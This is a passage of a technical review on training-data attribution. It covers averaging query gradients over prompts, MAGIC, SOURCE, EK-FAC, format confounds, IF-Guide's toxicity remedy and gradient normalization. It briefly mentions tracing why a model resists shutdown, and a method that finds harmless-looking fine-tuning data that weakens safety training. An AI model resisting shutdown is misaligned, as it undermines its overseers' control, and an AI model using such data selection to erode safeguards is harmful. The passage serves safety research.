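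Quirke and colleagues' example configuration averages gradients over biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and uses a 3-billion-parameter model to score a pretraining dataset. It also turns on unit normalization, which changes how much each question counts if the normalization happens before the averaging.

### Differentiating through the training run

Averaging saves the most computation with methods that follow the training run itself, rather than using only the finished model as influence functions do. One such method, unrolled differentiation, treats all the training updates as one long calculation from the documents' weights to the finished parameters, and differentiates through it. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does this exactly for training procedures that respond smoothly to small changes in those weights.

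Their algorithm begins with the query gradient at the final parameters, $\Delta_T = \nabla f(\theta_T)$, and works backward from the last update to the first. For plain gradient descent with step size $\eta_t$, each update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{i \in B_t} w_i \nabla L(z_i, \theta_t),$$

where $B_t$ is the batch of documents used at step $t$ and $w_i$ is the weight of document $i$, normally 1. Going back one step turns the gradient with respect to the later parameters into one with respect to the earlier parameters:

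$$\Delta_t = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\Delta_{t+1}.$$

$H_t$ is the curvature of the batch loss at that step. Every time document $i$ appears in a batch, the algorithm adds $-\eta_t\, \nabla L(z_i, \theta_t)^\top \Delta_{t+1}$ to that document's score. Other optimizers make the formulas longer but don't change the structure.

Each backward step multiplies $\Delta$ by a matrix that doesn't depend on the query, so the whole pass is linear in the query gradient. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, write this as a matrix product. Let $V$ hold one query gradient per column, and let column $i$ of $J$ describe how the final parameters respond to the weight of document $i$. The influence matrix is then

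$$Y = V^\top J,$$

and a backward pass that starts from the combination $Vz$ returns $z^\top Y$. Setting every entry of $z$ to $1/M$ gives the averaged scores in one pass. The computer never has to form $J$, which would need a row for every parameter and a column for every document.

Ilyas and Engstrom found that one such pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Separate queries each need their own pass, so 300 prompts would take as much compute as 900 to 1,500 training runs, while their average would take only as much as three to five. The compute EK-FAC needs stays roughly constant as the number of queries grows. For a single test image and a small image classifier, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one GPU, and EK-FAC was 20 to 100 times slower. With averaging, MAGIC needs no more compute for a disposition measured over hundreds of prompts than for a single query.

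The backward pass needs the state of the model at every training step, in reverse order. Storing every state would take too much space, so the algorithm saves some and recomputes the rest. Quirke and colleagues added a version to Bergson that recomputes less but uses more disk space. They also point out that when a developer has released only the finished weights, researchers can use MAGIC only on fine-tuning they run themselves.

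Quirke and colleagues tested MAGIC with an averaged query on a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 130 million tokens, mostly about hazardous biology. The query combined questions from a biosecurity benchmark. Retraining without the 10 percent of tokens that MAGIC ranked as most helpful raised the loss on the benchmark by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing a random 10 percent. This query measured knowledge, not a disposition, but the computation is the same for both.

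SOURCE, introduced in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024), is a compromise between the two approaches. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradients and curvature as constant within each. The result looks like an influence function with extra matrices for the later segments, and is still linear in the query gradient. The paper used six saved versions of the model, so SOURCE needed about six times as much compute as influence functions. Averaging the prompts' gradients doesn't reduce that factor, because it comes from estimating the curvature and computing the document gradients six times.

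### How well the scores predict retraining

The usual test of such scores is the linear datamodeling score, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, defined for comparing attribution methods. For one query, it works as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, for instance by leaving out a different 1 percent each time.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure $f$.
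3. Predict the outcome for each subset by adding up the influence scores of the documents in it.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the measured values.

Researchers then average the correlation over queries. A score of 1 means the method puts the retrained models in the right order, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Only the order counts, so predictions that are all ten times too large can still get a perfect score. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough for a good estimate.

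Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They used 50 test items as queries, along with 400 retrained models. One of the four methods, TrackStar, is an influence-function method that compresses gradients to handle very large datasets.

| Method | What it uses | Mean rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.98 |
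| SOURCE | A few segments of training | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The finished model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The finished model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

These large differences justify the library's advice to use the method closest to full unrolling that the available compute allows. Averaging the prompts makes MAGIC feasible more often. But the queries here were single test items, so the comparison doesn't show how the methods would rank for an average over prompts. If much of EK-FAC's error varies from item to item, averaging would reduce it more than it would reduce MAGIC's error, which is already small.

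The top of a ranking may also be useful even when the correlation is low. Random subsets of the same size tend to have similar effects, so they are hard to put in order. Removing only the highest-ranked documents should have a larger effect. Bae and colleagues also ran that test, checking whether the removal made the retrained model misclassify particular test examples.

Step 3 also relies on linearity, this time across documents, where it is only an approximation. If the training data contains two copies of a text, removing either one may change little because the other remains, but removing both may change a lot. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) therefore warns that summed document scores do not equal the effect of the group. MAGIC's predictions get worse as researchers remove more data. For an image classifier, Chen and colleagues measured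 a correlation of 0.91 when they removed 1 percent of the training set and 0.78 when they removed 5 percent.

MAGIC's 0.98 also comes from favorable conditions. MAGIC was tested on fine-tuning, and the retrained models shared the original's random choices, such as the order of the data. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and the method broke down over a full run. The gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent with each step backward. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4 percent compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$, while the largest ordinary 32-bit floating-point number is about $10^{38}$. Almost 45 percent of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of the gradient prevented the overflow, but the correlation with retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22. Over windows of 100 steps in a somewhat larger model, the correlation was 0.86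 to 0.99.

Even the accurate rankings held only for the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the rankings of the same blocks of text had a correlation of at most 0.09. Patterns across types of data did carry over between runs, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. If the same is true of dispositions, a MAGIC ranking may explain why one model resists shutdown without identifying the documents that would make a model from another run do so.

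Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging the predictions over several training runs when the question is about the training procedure rather than one model. This requires a separate backward pass for each run, because each run has its own final parameters and its own $J$, but each pass can still cover all the prompts.

### Where linearity ends

A researcher may prefer to attribute the logarithm of the behavior rate, or some other increasing function of it. Applying the function after averaging over prompts leaves the ranking of documents unchanged, because it multiplies every document's score by the same positive number. Applying it to each prompt before averaging reweights the prompts and can change the ranking, as in the earlier comparison of probabilities with log-probabilities. This still produces a single query gradient, which needs one curvature correction or one pass back through training.

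The shortcut fails when the nonlinear step comes after the scoring. Suppose document A scores 4, −2 and −2 on three prompts and document B scores 1 on each. B has the higher average (1 against 0), but A has the higher maximum (4 against 1). The averaged query gradient gives only the averages, which aren't enough to recover the maximums. Taking the absolute value of each score, or counting the prompts on which a document ranks in the top ten, also requires a separate score for each prompt.

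*LESS* (2024), a method for selecting fine-tuning data, divides its target examples into subtasks and averages the gradients within each one. It then gives each training example its highest score on any subtask, to find examples that help with at least one subtask even if they do nothing for the others. For each saved version of the model, this takes one averaged gradient per subtask, which is more than a single overall average but far fewer than one gradient per target example.

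With influence functions, query batching makes it possible to score prompts separately with fairly little compute. MAGIC needs a full pass for each prompt, so Chen and colleagues looked for ways to estimate the separate scores from fewer passes. They tested these on 500 queries, using a GPT-2-style model fine-tuned on short children's stories. Running all 500 passes gave a correlation with retraining of 0.995. Their best method for using fewer passes reached 0.39 with 50 and 0.55 with 100. Accurate scores for individual prompts still seem to need many more than 100 passes, while the average over all 500 needs one.

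## How averaging changes which documents rank highest

An averaged query gives each document the mean of its scores on the individual prompts. A document that ranks first for one prompt can therefore rank much lower under the averaged query, and the top document under the averaged query may not have ranked first for any prompt. Which documents move depends on what the prompts' query gradients have in common.

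### Shared parts and own parts

Each prompt's query gradient can be written as a sum,

$$\nabla f_j = s + u_j,$$

where $s$ is the part that all the prompts share and $u_j$ belongs to prompt $j$ alone. If the model refuses every request in the set, $s$ includes refusing. The topic of the request and the particular words of the reply go into $u_j$. The average over $M$ prompts is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^M \nabla f_j = s + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^M u_j.$$

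Averaging leaves $s$ unchanged. If the own parts all have length $\ell$ and are at right angles to each other, their sum has length $\ell\sqrt{M}$, so their average has length $\ell/\sqrt{M}$. With 300 prompts, that is about 6 percent of $\ell$.

Take a model with four parameters and identity curvature, so that the curvature correction changes nothing and a score is a plain dot product. The first coordinate is refusal, and the other three are topics: locks, malware and forged checks. Three refused requests, one on each topic, have the query gradients

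$$(2,3,0,0), \qquad (2,0,3,0), \qquad (2,0,0,3).$$

We represent each document by the direction in which training on it moves the parameters, $-\nabla L(z)$. Document A, a locksmith's manual, is $(0,4,0,0)$. Document B, a transcript in which a clerk repeatedly refuses requests, is $(3,0,0,0)$. On the first prompt A scores 12 and B scores 6, so someone who ran only that query would conclude that the manual matters twice as much. On the other two prompts A scores 0 and B still scores 6. The averages are 4 for A and 6 for B, so B ranks higher over all three prompts. Scoring each document once against the averaged query gradient, $(2,1,1,1)$, gives the same two numbers.

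With two prompts the documents would tie at 6. With 300 prompts on 300 topics, A's average would be 0.04. A's average falls this fast only because a single prompt is about locks; if half the prompts were, it would still be 6. A closer match would also stay ahead for longer. A lock document with ten times A's score would fall behind B only once the set covered more than 20 topics. The documents that rank highest for a single prompt, out of millions, are unusually close matches, so a real prompt set probably needs far more than three topics.

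### What single queries return

If each prompt's own part is large, single-prompt rankings should be full of documents that match the query's topic or wording. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, measured how closely these rankings resemble those from a word search. For each of 100 prompts, they ranked 100,000 training documents once by EK-FAC influence and once with BM25, a standard search formula that counts the words a document shares with the query and gives rare words more weight.

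For OLMo2-1B, a small open model, the 100 most influential documents and BM25's top 100 had 11 percent of their documents in common. Two unrelated rankings would share 0.1 percent, so shared wording matters, but it is not the only factor, since 89 percent of the most influential documents were missing from BM25's list. The overlap ranged from almost complete for some prompts to none for others. It dropped to 1 percent when the researchers left out the curvature correction, which counts against the idea that word matching is just an artifact of crude approximations.

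A document can share words with the query and still be relevant. A passage about turning people down, for example, will share words with a refusal. *Under the Influence* tested whether high-scoring documents have the property of interest, using training data in which the property was known. The researchers removed every sentence with a given grammatical construction, or every sentence that supported a given fact, and trained a second model on the rest. They then kept only the queries that the full model got right and the second model got wrong, and looked at the ten most influential sentences for each query.

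Results were worst for factual queries. For a query such as "Paris is the capital of France", 66 percent of the highest-ranked training sentences for a model trained on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names, and 19 percent mentioned both. Some of these scores may well be correct, because a sentence that mentions only Paris can make the model more likely to answer "Paris" to almost any question. But such a sentence explains why the model produced that word, not how it learned the fact.

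*Concept Influence* describes a case closer to a disposition. A model fine-tuned on misaligned opinions answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. Influence functions gave the highest scores to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and dining, which matched the asides in the answer but were unrelated to its malice.

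The highest-scoring training example does not always match the topic of the prompt. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) studied how confident models say they are in their answers. It separated training examples related to the content of the question from those related to expressing confidence, and recorded which kind scored highest for each test question. For two OLMo models, more than half of the top examples were related to expressing confidence and came from pretraining data. For a third, OLMo2-7B, the largest group was related to content. The paper warns that relying on the top example alone can mislead, and recommends using statistics over many retrieved examples.

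Hardly anyone seems to have ranked the same documents both by single prompts and by their average. Paulo and colleagues compared queries built from different groups of their 44 questions, but each query was still an average over many questions. *Concept Influence* reports little difference between using the top one and the top five data points for its queries, but it compared the effects of filtering, not the rankings. Half of the training data was also misaligned, so even a poor ranking would have picked out many misaligned examples.

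The missing experiment would take little compute, because a single pass through the corpus with the prompts kept separate gives both the per-prompt and the averaged rankings. One could count how many of each prompt's top 100 documents stay in the averaged top 100, then retrain once without the documents that dropped out and once without those that replaced them. For now, the claim that averaging ranks documents better for a disposition rests mainly on the algebra and on evidence that single queries often return topic matches.

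There is also evidence of a problem that averaging cannot fix. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two chat models on 20 harmful examples mixed with varying numbers of harmless ones. They queried each model with one harmful prompt at a time and checked whether the top-ranked training example was harmful. On Llama 2, three gradient-based methods ranked a harmful example first 92 to 95 percent of the time when there were equal numbers of each kind, but only 7.3, 0.3 and 0.1 percent of the time when there were 230 harmless examples. For a request about insider trading, one method's top example was advice on recycling paper, and the other two methods ranked an explanation of linear regression first.

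Picking an example at random from that mixture would find a harmful one 8 percent of the time. If the errors came only from each prompt's own topic, the methods should have done at least about that well. A rate near zero suggests that something was moving harmless examples to the top of the ranking for nearly every prompt. On Mistral, the other model, the rates were 10 to 21 percent, so this effect doesn't appear on every model. The recycling advice and the insider-trading answer are both numbered lists, so shared format is one possible cause. Another is that a few examples have very large gradients. Either way, an effect that acts on every prompt is part of $s$, which averaging keeps.

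### Features that every prompt shares

Prompts in a set usually have more in common than the disposition. The replies may all be polite paragraphs in English from an assistant, or all follow the same template. Add a fifth coordinate to the example for this format, and let every query gradient have size 5 in it:

$$(2,3,0,0,5), \qquad (2,0,3,0,5), \qquad (2,0,0,3,5).$$

Document C, $(0,0,0,0,2)$, has the same format as the replies but contains no refusal. It scores 10 on every prompt, so its average is 10, which is higher than the averages of A and B. Adding more prompts of the same kind won't change the ranking.

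The remedy is to measure the format separately and subtract it. Collect a comparison set of prompts and replies with the same format but no refusal, average the same measurement function over it, and call the result $c$. Because scores are linear in the query gradient, subtracting the comparison scores is the same as subtracting the comparison gradient first:

$$I_f(z) - I_c(z) = -\big(\nabla f - \nabla c\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

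This adds the gradients of the comparison prompts to the work, and nothing for each training document. If the comparison average is $(0,0,0,0,5)$, the difference is $(2,1,1,1,0)$:

| Document | First prompt | Average of three | Average minus comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (locks) | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| B (refusal) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C (format) | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A well-matched comparison set can also remove the topics from the query. If its prompts are harmless requests about locks, malware and forged checks, its average is $(0,1,1,1,5)$, the difference is $(2,0,0,0,0)$, and A drops to 0 as well. But a badly matched set can make the ranking worse. If the model half-refuses the comparison prompts too, so that their average is $(1,0,0,0,5)$, the difference is $(1,1,1,1,0)$, B scores only 3, and the locksmith's manual ranks first again with 4. If the comparison replies have only part of the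 format, the rest of it stays in the query.

Subtraction also changes what the scores measure, so that a positive score now means a document raises the likelihood of the refusals more than that of the comparison replies. This is usually closer to what a researcher studying a behavior rate wants, because a document that makes every kind of reply equally more likely doesn't change the balance between refusing and complying. The centered judge scores that Paulo and colleagues used already include such a comparison, between better and worse answers to the same question.

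Before the recent work on dispositions, *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) used averages to search harmless-looking fine-tuning data for examples that weaken a model's safety training. It ranked examples by how close their gradients were to the average gradient of a harmful set and how far they were from the average of a safe set. Fine-tuning on the 100 examples it picked made models much more harmful than fine-tuning on 100 random ones, and about as harmful as fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful ones.

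*Under the Influence* applied the same idea one prompt at a time. Each of its test sentences comes with a wrong version that differs in as little as one word, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers subtracted each training sentence's influence on the wrong version from its influence on the right one, which cancels most of the influence due to topic and format. For two of the four constructions, and for facts, using the correct sentence alone gave much the same ranking. The subtraction was essential for the other two, which were reflexives like "himself" and words like "anymore" that need a negation.

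Even with the subtraction, the share of top-ten sentences that contained the construction varied widely. The best results were 86 percent for sentences like "There are few cars" and 30 percent for reflexives. BM25 reached 100 percent on reflexives, presumably because the pair differs only in the reflexive, so a search for that word finds the construction. Many of the apparent misses were related: "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive but could still help a model learn that "boy" goes with "him". When the researchers averaged the subtracted scores over whole groups of sentences, those with the property scored higher than the rest in most combinations of construction, method and model size. Averages can pick up a signal too weak to fill the top ten. But these averages covered training sentences as well as queries, so they don't show how averaging over queries alone would change the top of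 a ranking.

### Task templates in fact tracing

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar and used it to trace facts learned by an 8-billion-parameter model back to its 160 billion tokens of web text. The queries were filled-in templates, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". The format problem appeared in the results, where many of the top documents resembled the template but had no connection to the fact.

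Chang and colleagues changed TrackStar's correction matrix instead of subtracting an average. TrackStar multiplies gradients by this matrix to shrink directions in which gradients tend to be large, and researchers normally estimate it from training documents. Chang and colleagues mixed in a second estimate from the evaluation queries and gave it 90 or 99 percent of the weight, depending on the dataset. Directions that are large across the queries, such as the template, then count for less. They set the mixture to shrink roughly the top 1,000 of about 65,000 gradient components.

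The same correction could make the results worse for a disposition. When tracing facts, the queries share a template but each has its own fact, so shrinking the shared part of their gradients helps. Refused requests share the refusal as well as the format. The three gradients in the example contain refusal and format in a fixed ratio of 2 to 5, so a matrix estimated from those three alone can't separate them. It would shrink both and make the topics more prominent again. A comparison set solves this problem because it contains the format without the refusal.

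*STRIDE* (2026) also favors what is particular to each query, but its purpose is to pick fine-tuning data for a task. It scores each training example by its best rank on any of the task's test questions, since different questions may depend on different parts of the data. That rule would keep the locksmith's manual, which would be the right choice if the goal were to answer questions about locks.

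A list of odd-looking documents is also weak evidence that the scores are wrong. BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but when Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer more. Some passages that never state a fact still make the model more likely to produce it, for example by making a name or a type of answer more common.

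### Toxic text and the IF-Guide remedy

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) make the fullest attempt to repair an averaged query for a disposition in *IF-GUIDE*. The disposition is toxicity, the tendency to continue a prompt with insults, threats or slurs. They began with the standard method, averaging the gradients of the log-probabilities of toxic continuations to prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public benchmark, and scoring a billion tokens of web text with EK-FAC. They had first tried continuations written by the model under study, but too few of those were toxic and they were too similar.

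They then removed the highest-scoring documents and trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, from scratch on the rest. Removing up to 10 percent of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half of it lowered toxicity by 33 percent, but also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a standard measure of prediction error, by 21 percent. The query already covered a wide range of toxic text, so too narrow a range of topics is very unlikely to explain the limited reductions. The researchers found that high-scoring documents often contained common harmless tokens, such as punctuation and "the". These documents correspond to document C, since toxic sentences also contain commas and articles.

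Their remedy starts with the subtraction. They averaged the gradients of non-toxic continuations from the same benchmark and took them away from the toxic average. Drawing both sets from one benchmark keeps the format the same. The full method, IF-Guide, then goes further:

1. It scores each token separately, because a long document may contain only one toxic sentence.
2. It ranks documents by how many very high-scoring tokens they contain and by the sum of those scores.
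3. Going down that ranking, it selects the high-scoring tokens and one neighbor on each side, up to 2 percent of all tokens.
4. During training, it reverses the sign of the loss on the selected tokens, so that the model learns to make them less likely.

To measure the effect, Coalson and colleagues sampled 25 continuations per prompt and counted the prompts for which a classifier called at least one of them toxic. The results for Pythia-410M separate the choice of tokens from the penalty:

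| Training | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 57.5% |
| Documents flagged by a toxicity classifier replaced | 33% |
| IF-Guide's tokens ignored | 26% |
| IF-Guide's tokens penalized | 9% |

The row with ignored tokens is the most informative about attribution. Leaving 2 percent of the tokens out of the loss more than halved the rate, and it did better than filtering with the classifier that graded the results. Filtering with the plain averaged query, on the smaller model, removed five times as much text and had a much smaller effect. So influence scores can locate the sources of toxicity much better than the first experiment suggested.

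It is unclear how much of this is due to the subtraction, because the researchers varied the other steps one at a time but not that one. Subtraction alone was not enough in their early experiments, where they simply took the tokens with the highest subtracted scores. The number of neighbors also made a large difference. With the penalty on, the rate was 43 percent with no neighbors, 9 percent with one on each side and 45 percent with two. Even the finished method sometimes gave high scores to documents that mostly repeat the same few tokens.

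Subtraction also can't separate toxicity from its vocabulary, because the comparison set lacks both. On Pythia-1B, IF-Guide cut the toxicity rate from 59 to 6.5 percent. Under a classifier trained to detect implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes in polite language, the rate for the same continuations fell from 56 to 23 percent. Rates from two classifiers are hard to compare, but the smaller drop is what one would expect if much of the query gradient reflected swear words.

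### When the vocabulary is the confound

Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, ran into this problem while studying which kinds of writing make a model more concerned about animal welfare. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on 100 short passages with a feature such as moral vocabulary, and another on 100 matched passages without it. At first they measured how well each model predicted a set of texts about animal welfare, and moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to have strong effects. When they rewrote the passages so that both versions used almost the same welfare-related words, the effects nearly vanished. The models had learned the vocabulary, which helped them predict every text in the set.

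They replaced the measure with 50 questions, each with two prepared answers. One answer endorses the pro-welfare conclusion. The other acknowledges the concern but concludes differently, and the two share about 94 percent of their welfare-related words. The measure is the difference in log-probability per token, averaged over the questions:

$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50}\left(\frac{\log p_\theta(y_j^{+} \mid x_j)}{T_j^{+}} - \frac{\log p_\theta(y_j^{-} \mid x_j)}{T_j^{-}}\right).$$

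Here $y_j^+$ and $y_j^-$ are the pro-welfare answer and its counterpart, and $T_j^+$ and $T_j^-$ are their lengths in tokens. Nine of the ten features now had a statistically significant effect. Moral vocabulary strengthened the preference for pro-welfare answers, and hedging weakened it.

Brazilek and Dunn used this function to compare fine-tuned models, but it is differentiable, so it could also serve unchanged as an attribution query. Its query gradient would contain little welfare vocabulary, because the two answers nearly cancel, but it would keep whatever differences remain between them. The pro-welfare answers tend to be plainer statements and the others contain more concessions, so a document full of blunt assertions about any subject could still get a positive score.

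## Gradient size and score normalization

An influence score is a dot product, so it depends on the lengths of both gradients as well as on the angle between them. Write $d = -\nabla L(z)$ for the direction in which training on a document moves the parameters. With identity curvature, the score is

$$\nabla f^\top d = \lVert \nabla f\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert\,\cos(\nabla f, d).$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A document with a very long gradient can rank high for almost any query, even if its cosine with the query is small. Likewise, a prompt with a very long gradient can outweigh all the other prompts in an average.

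### Documents with large gradients

Without the format coordinate, the three refused requests about locks, malware and forged checks have the average query gradient $(2,1,1,1)$. Document B, the clerk's transcript, has gradient $(3,0,0,0)$ and scores 6. A new document D, a second locksmith's manual with gradient $d = (0,10,0,0)$, contains no refusals but scores 10, more than B. The first manual, A, scored only 4. D's gradient points in the same direction as A's but is two and a half times as long.

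Unit normalization divides each gradient by its length. B becomes $(1,0,0,0)$ and scores 2, while D becomes $(0,1,0,0)$ and scores 1, as does A.

*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) measured how often large gradients cause this problem in an image classifier. It listed the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images. Only 4,869 different images filled the 50,000 places on these lists. Many of the images that influence functions rank highly are outliers or mislabeled, which gives them a high loss and a large gradient. The model gave the listed images' own labels an average probability of only 0.511.

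The proposed remedy, relative influence, selects the training example that most changes the prediction for a given amount of change to the model. Its two versions measure the change to the model differently. With the second version, the lists contained about 26,000 different images, and the average probability was 0.928.

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) uses a simpler correction that divides by the length of the raw training gradient. The table gives all of these scores for general curvature $H$.

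| Score | Formula | Quantity that is equal for all documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence | $\nabla f^\top H^{-1} d$ | Extra weight in training |
| Relative influence, by parameters | $\nabla f^\top H^{-1} d \,/\, \lVert H^{-1} d\rVert$ | Size of the change in the parameters |
| Relative influence, by loss | $\nabla f^\top H^{-1} d \,/\, \sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d}$ | Expected size of the change in the model's log-probabilities |
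| Renormalized influence | $\nabla f^\top H^{-1} d \,/\, \lVert d\rVert$ | Length of the document's gradient |

With identity curvature, the last three are the same. Heavy damping makes the corrected curvature close to a multiple of the identity, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) notes that relative influence and gradient cosine then rank training examples in much the same way for a single query.

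Hammoudeh and Lowd were worried that influence scores rank some training examples too low. By the chain rule, a training example's gradient contains the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output as a factor. For a token the model predicts with probability $p$, that derivative is proportional to $1-p$, so it is close to zero when the model is confident. Hammoudeh and Lowd call the resulting reduction in influence scores the low-loss penalty.

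They demonstrated it with 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labeled "airplane". Networks trained on the photographs alone labeled handwritten zeros as airplanes little more often than chance. Networks trained on both sets always did, so the 150 zeros were clearly responsible. Yet for a new zero, influence functions ranked photographs of frogs highest, because the networks had learned the training zeros so well that the zeros' gradients were tiny. After renormalization, the five highest-ranked training images were consistently zeros.

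The same could easily happen with a disposition. If thousands of fine-tuning examples teach a model to refuse in similar words, the loss on each one ends up low because the model also trained on the others. Their gradients are therefore small at the end of training, even though the examples together produced the disposition.

Gradient size also varies between the layers of a network. In one of Hammoudeh and Lowd's image classifiers, two layers with 0.04 percent of the parameters accounted for more than half of the length of a test image's gradient. They therefore also tried scaling each layer's gradient to length one. This scaling worked best in most of their tests on ordinary image data, where they removed the top-ranked images and retrained the classifier.

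### Prompts with large gradients

Suppose the answer about forged checks is much longer than the other two, and its query gradient is 10 times as large, at $(20,0,0,30)$. The average over the three prompts becomes $(8,1,1,10)$. Document E, a guide to forging checks with $d = (0,0,0,4)$, now scores 40, while B scores 24. Scaling each document's vector to length one doesn't help, because E still scores 10 and B scores 8.

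The solution is to scale each prompt's gradient to length one before averaging:

$$\bar u = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^M \frac{\nabla f_j}{\lVert \nabla f_j\rVert}.$$

Each of the three gradients contributes a vector of length one. Their average is about $(0.55, 0.28, 0.28, 0.28)$, and B again has the highest score. Scaling the average afterward instead would leave the ranking unchanged, because it divides every document's score by the same number.

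| Query | B | E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the gradients | 24 | 40 |
| Average, then scale to length one | 1.86 | 3.10 |
| Scale each to length one, then average | 1.66 | 1.11 |

Published methods differ on whether to average gradients before or after normalizing them. *LESS* averages the gradients in each subtask and then scales the average to length one, so a single large gradient can still dominate within a subtask. The *Gradient Preprocessing* page of the Bergson library's documentation gives a recipe that also averages the query gradients before normalizing. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) instead defines a training example's overall influence as its average cosine with all the queries, so every query counts equally.

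Scaling the prompts first still takes only one dot product per document. If $\hat d$ is the document's direction scaled to length one, then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_j \cos(\nabla f_j, d) = \bar u^\top \hat d.$$

Normalizing the prompt gradients takes extra work. Their individual lengths can't be recovered from a batch's summed gradient, so the software has to compute each prompt's gradient separately and scale it before adding it to the running average. A researcher can instead balance the prompts after scoring by standardizing each prompt's scores across documents.

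Once each prompt's gradient is scaled to length one, the choice between probabilities, log-probabilities and log-odds also makes no difference, because their gradients for a given prompt differ only by a positive factor. A prompt that the model refuses 90 percent of the time then counts as much as one that it refuses 0.1 percent of the time.

### Why the curvature correction comes first

For an ordinary influence score, it is enough to apply $H^{-1}$ to the query gradient, because

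$$\nabla f^\top H^{-1} d = (H^{-1}\nabla f)^\top d = (H^{-1/2}\nabla f)^\top (H^{-1/2} d).$$

$H^{-1/2}$ is the matrix that gives $H^{-1}$ when multiplied by itself. The three expressions are equal, but their vectors have different lengths, so scaling the vectors to length one gives different results.

Suppose a model has curvature 1 in the first direction and 4 in the second, the query gradient is $(2,6)$, and two documents have gradients $d = (1,0)$ and $d = (0,1)$. Applying $H^{-1}$ to the query gradient alone gives $(2, 1.5)$. Both document gradients already have length one, so normalizing them leaves the scores at 2 for $(1,0)$ and 1.5 for $(0,1)$.

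Applying $H^{-1/2}$ to both sides turns the query into $(2,3)$ and the documents into $(1,0)$ and $(0,0.5)$. Scaling the documents to length one then gives them scores of 2 and 3, which reverses their order. Scaling the query as well would divide both scores by the same number. The document $(0,1)$ has a smaller effect on $f$, but it changes the rest of the model's predictions much less, so its effect on $f$ is larger for the same overall change.

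The two-sided version gives the cosine in the influence function's geometry and ranks documents by relative influence measured by loss. As Bergson explains, a one-sided correction followed by unit normalization loses the effect of curvature on the lengths of the documents' gradients. This gives Hammoudeh and Lowd's renormalized influence, which is a valid score but not this cosine.

With curvature, the full calculation is:

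1. For each prompt, compute $\nabla f_j$, multiply it by $H^{-1/2}$, scale it to length one and add it to a running average.
2. For each document, compute $d$, multiply it by $H^{-1/2}$ and scale it to length one.
3. Take the dot product of the document's vector with the average.

This gives up some of the computational savings from averaging, because the curvature correction must run once for every prompt and once for every document instead of once in total. TrackStar keeps the computation manageable by compressing the gradients first. With EK-FAC, $H^{-1/2}$ is no harder to compute than $H^{-1}$, because we can take the square root of the curvature along each direction.

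### Scaling by the optimizer's statistics

Language models usually train with Adam or a similar optimizer, which divides each parameter's update by the typical size of that parameter's gradient. Attribution methods can do the same to their gradients:

$$g_k \;\to\; \frac{g_k}{\sqrt{v_k}+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient's entry for parameter $k$, $v_k$ is the average of its square over many examples, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This scaling keeps a few parameters with usually large gradients from dominating the dot product. Chang and colleagues point out that scaling both gradients in the dot product this way is equivalent to a curvature correction that treats every parameter separately.

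Optimizer scaling evens out differences between parameters but not between documents, so unit normalization is still needed. With $v_k$ fixed, doubling a document's gradient still doubles its score. TrackStar therefore uses both methods: it divides the gradient by the optimizer's statistics, compresses it, applies a correction matrix, and scales the result to unit length. The division has to come before the compression because compression mixes the parameters together.

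The order of optimizer scaling and averaging matters only in some versions. With fixed $v_k$, Bergson's optimizer scaling only divides by constants, so it gives the same result before or after averaging, although its documentation warns against scaling an averaged gradient because the operation is non-linear. *LESS* puts training gradients through Adam's full update rule, in which the new gradient also changes $v_k$, so the order does matter.

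### Answer length

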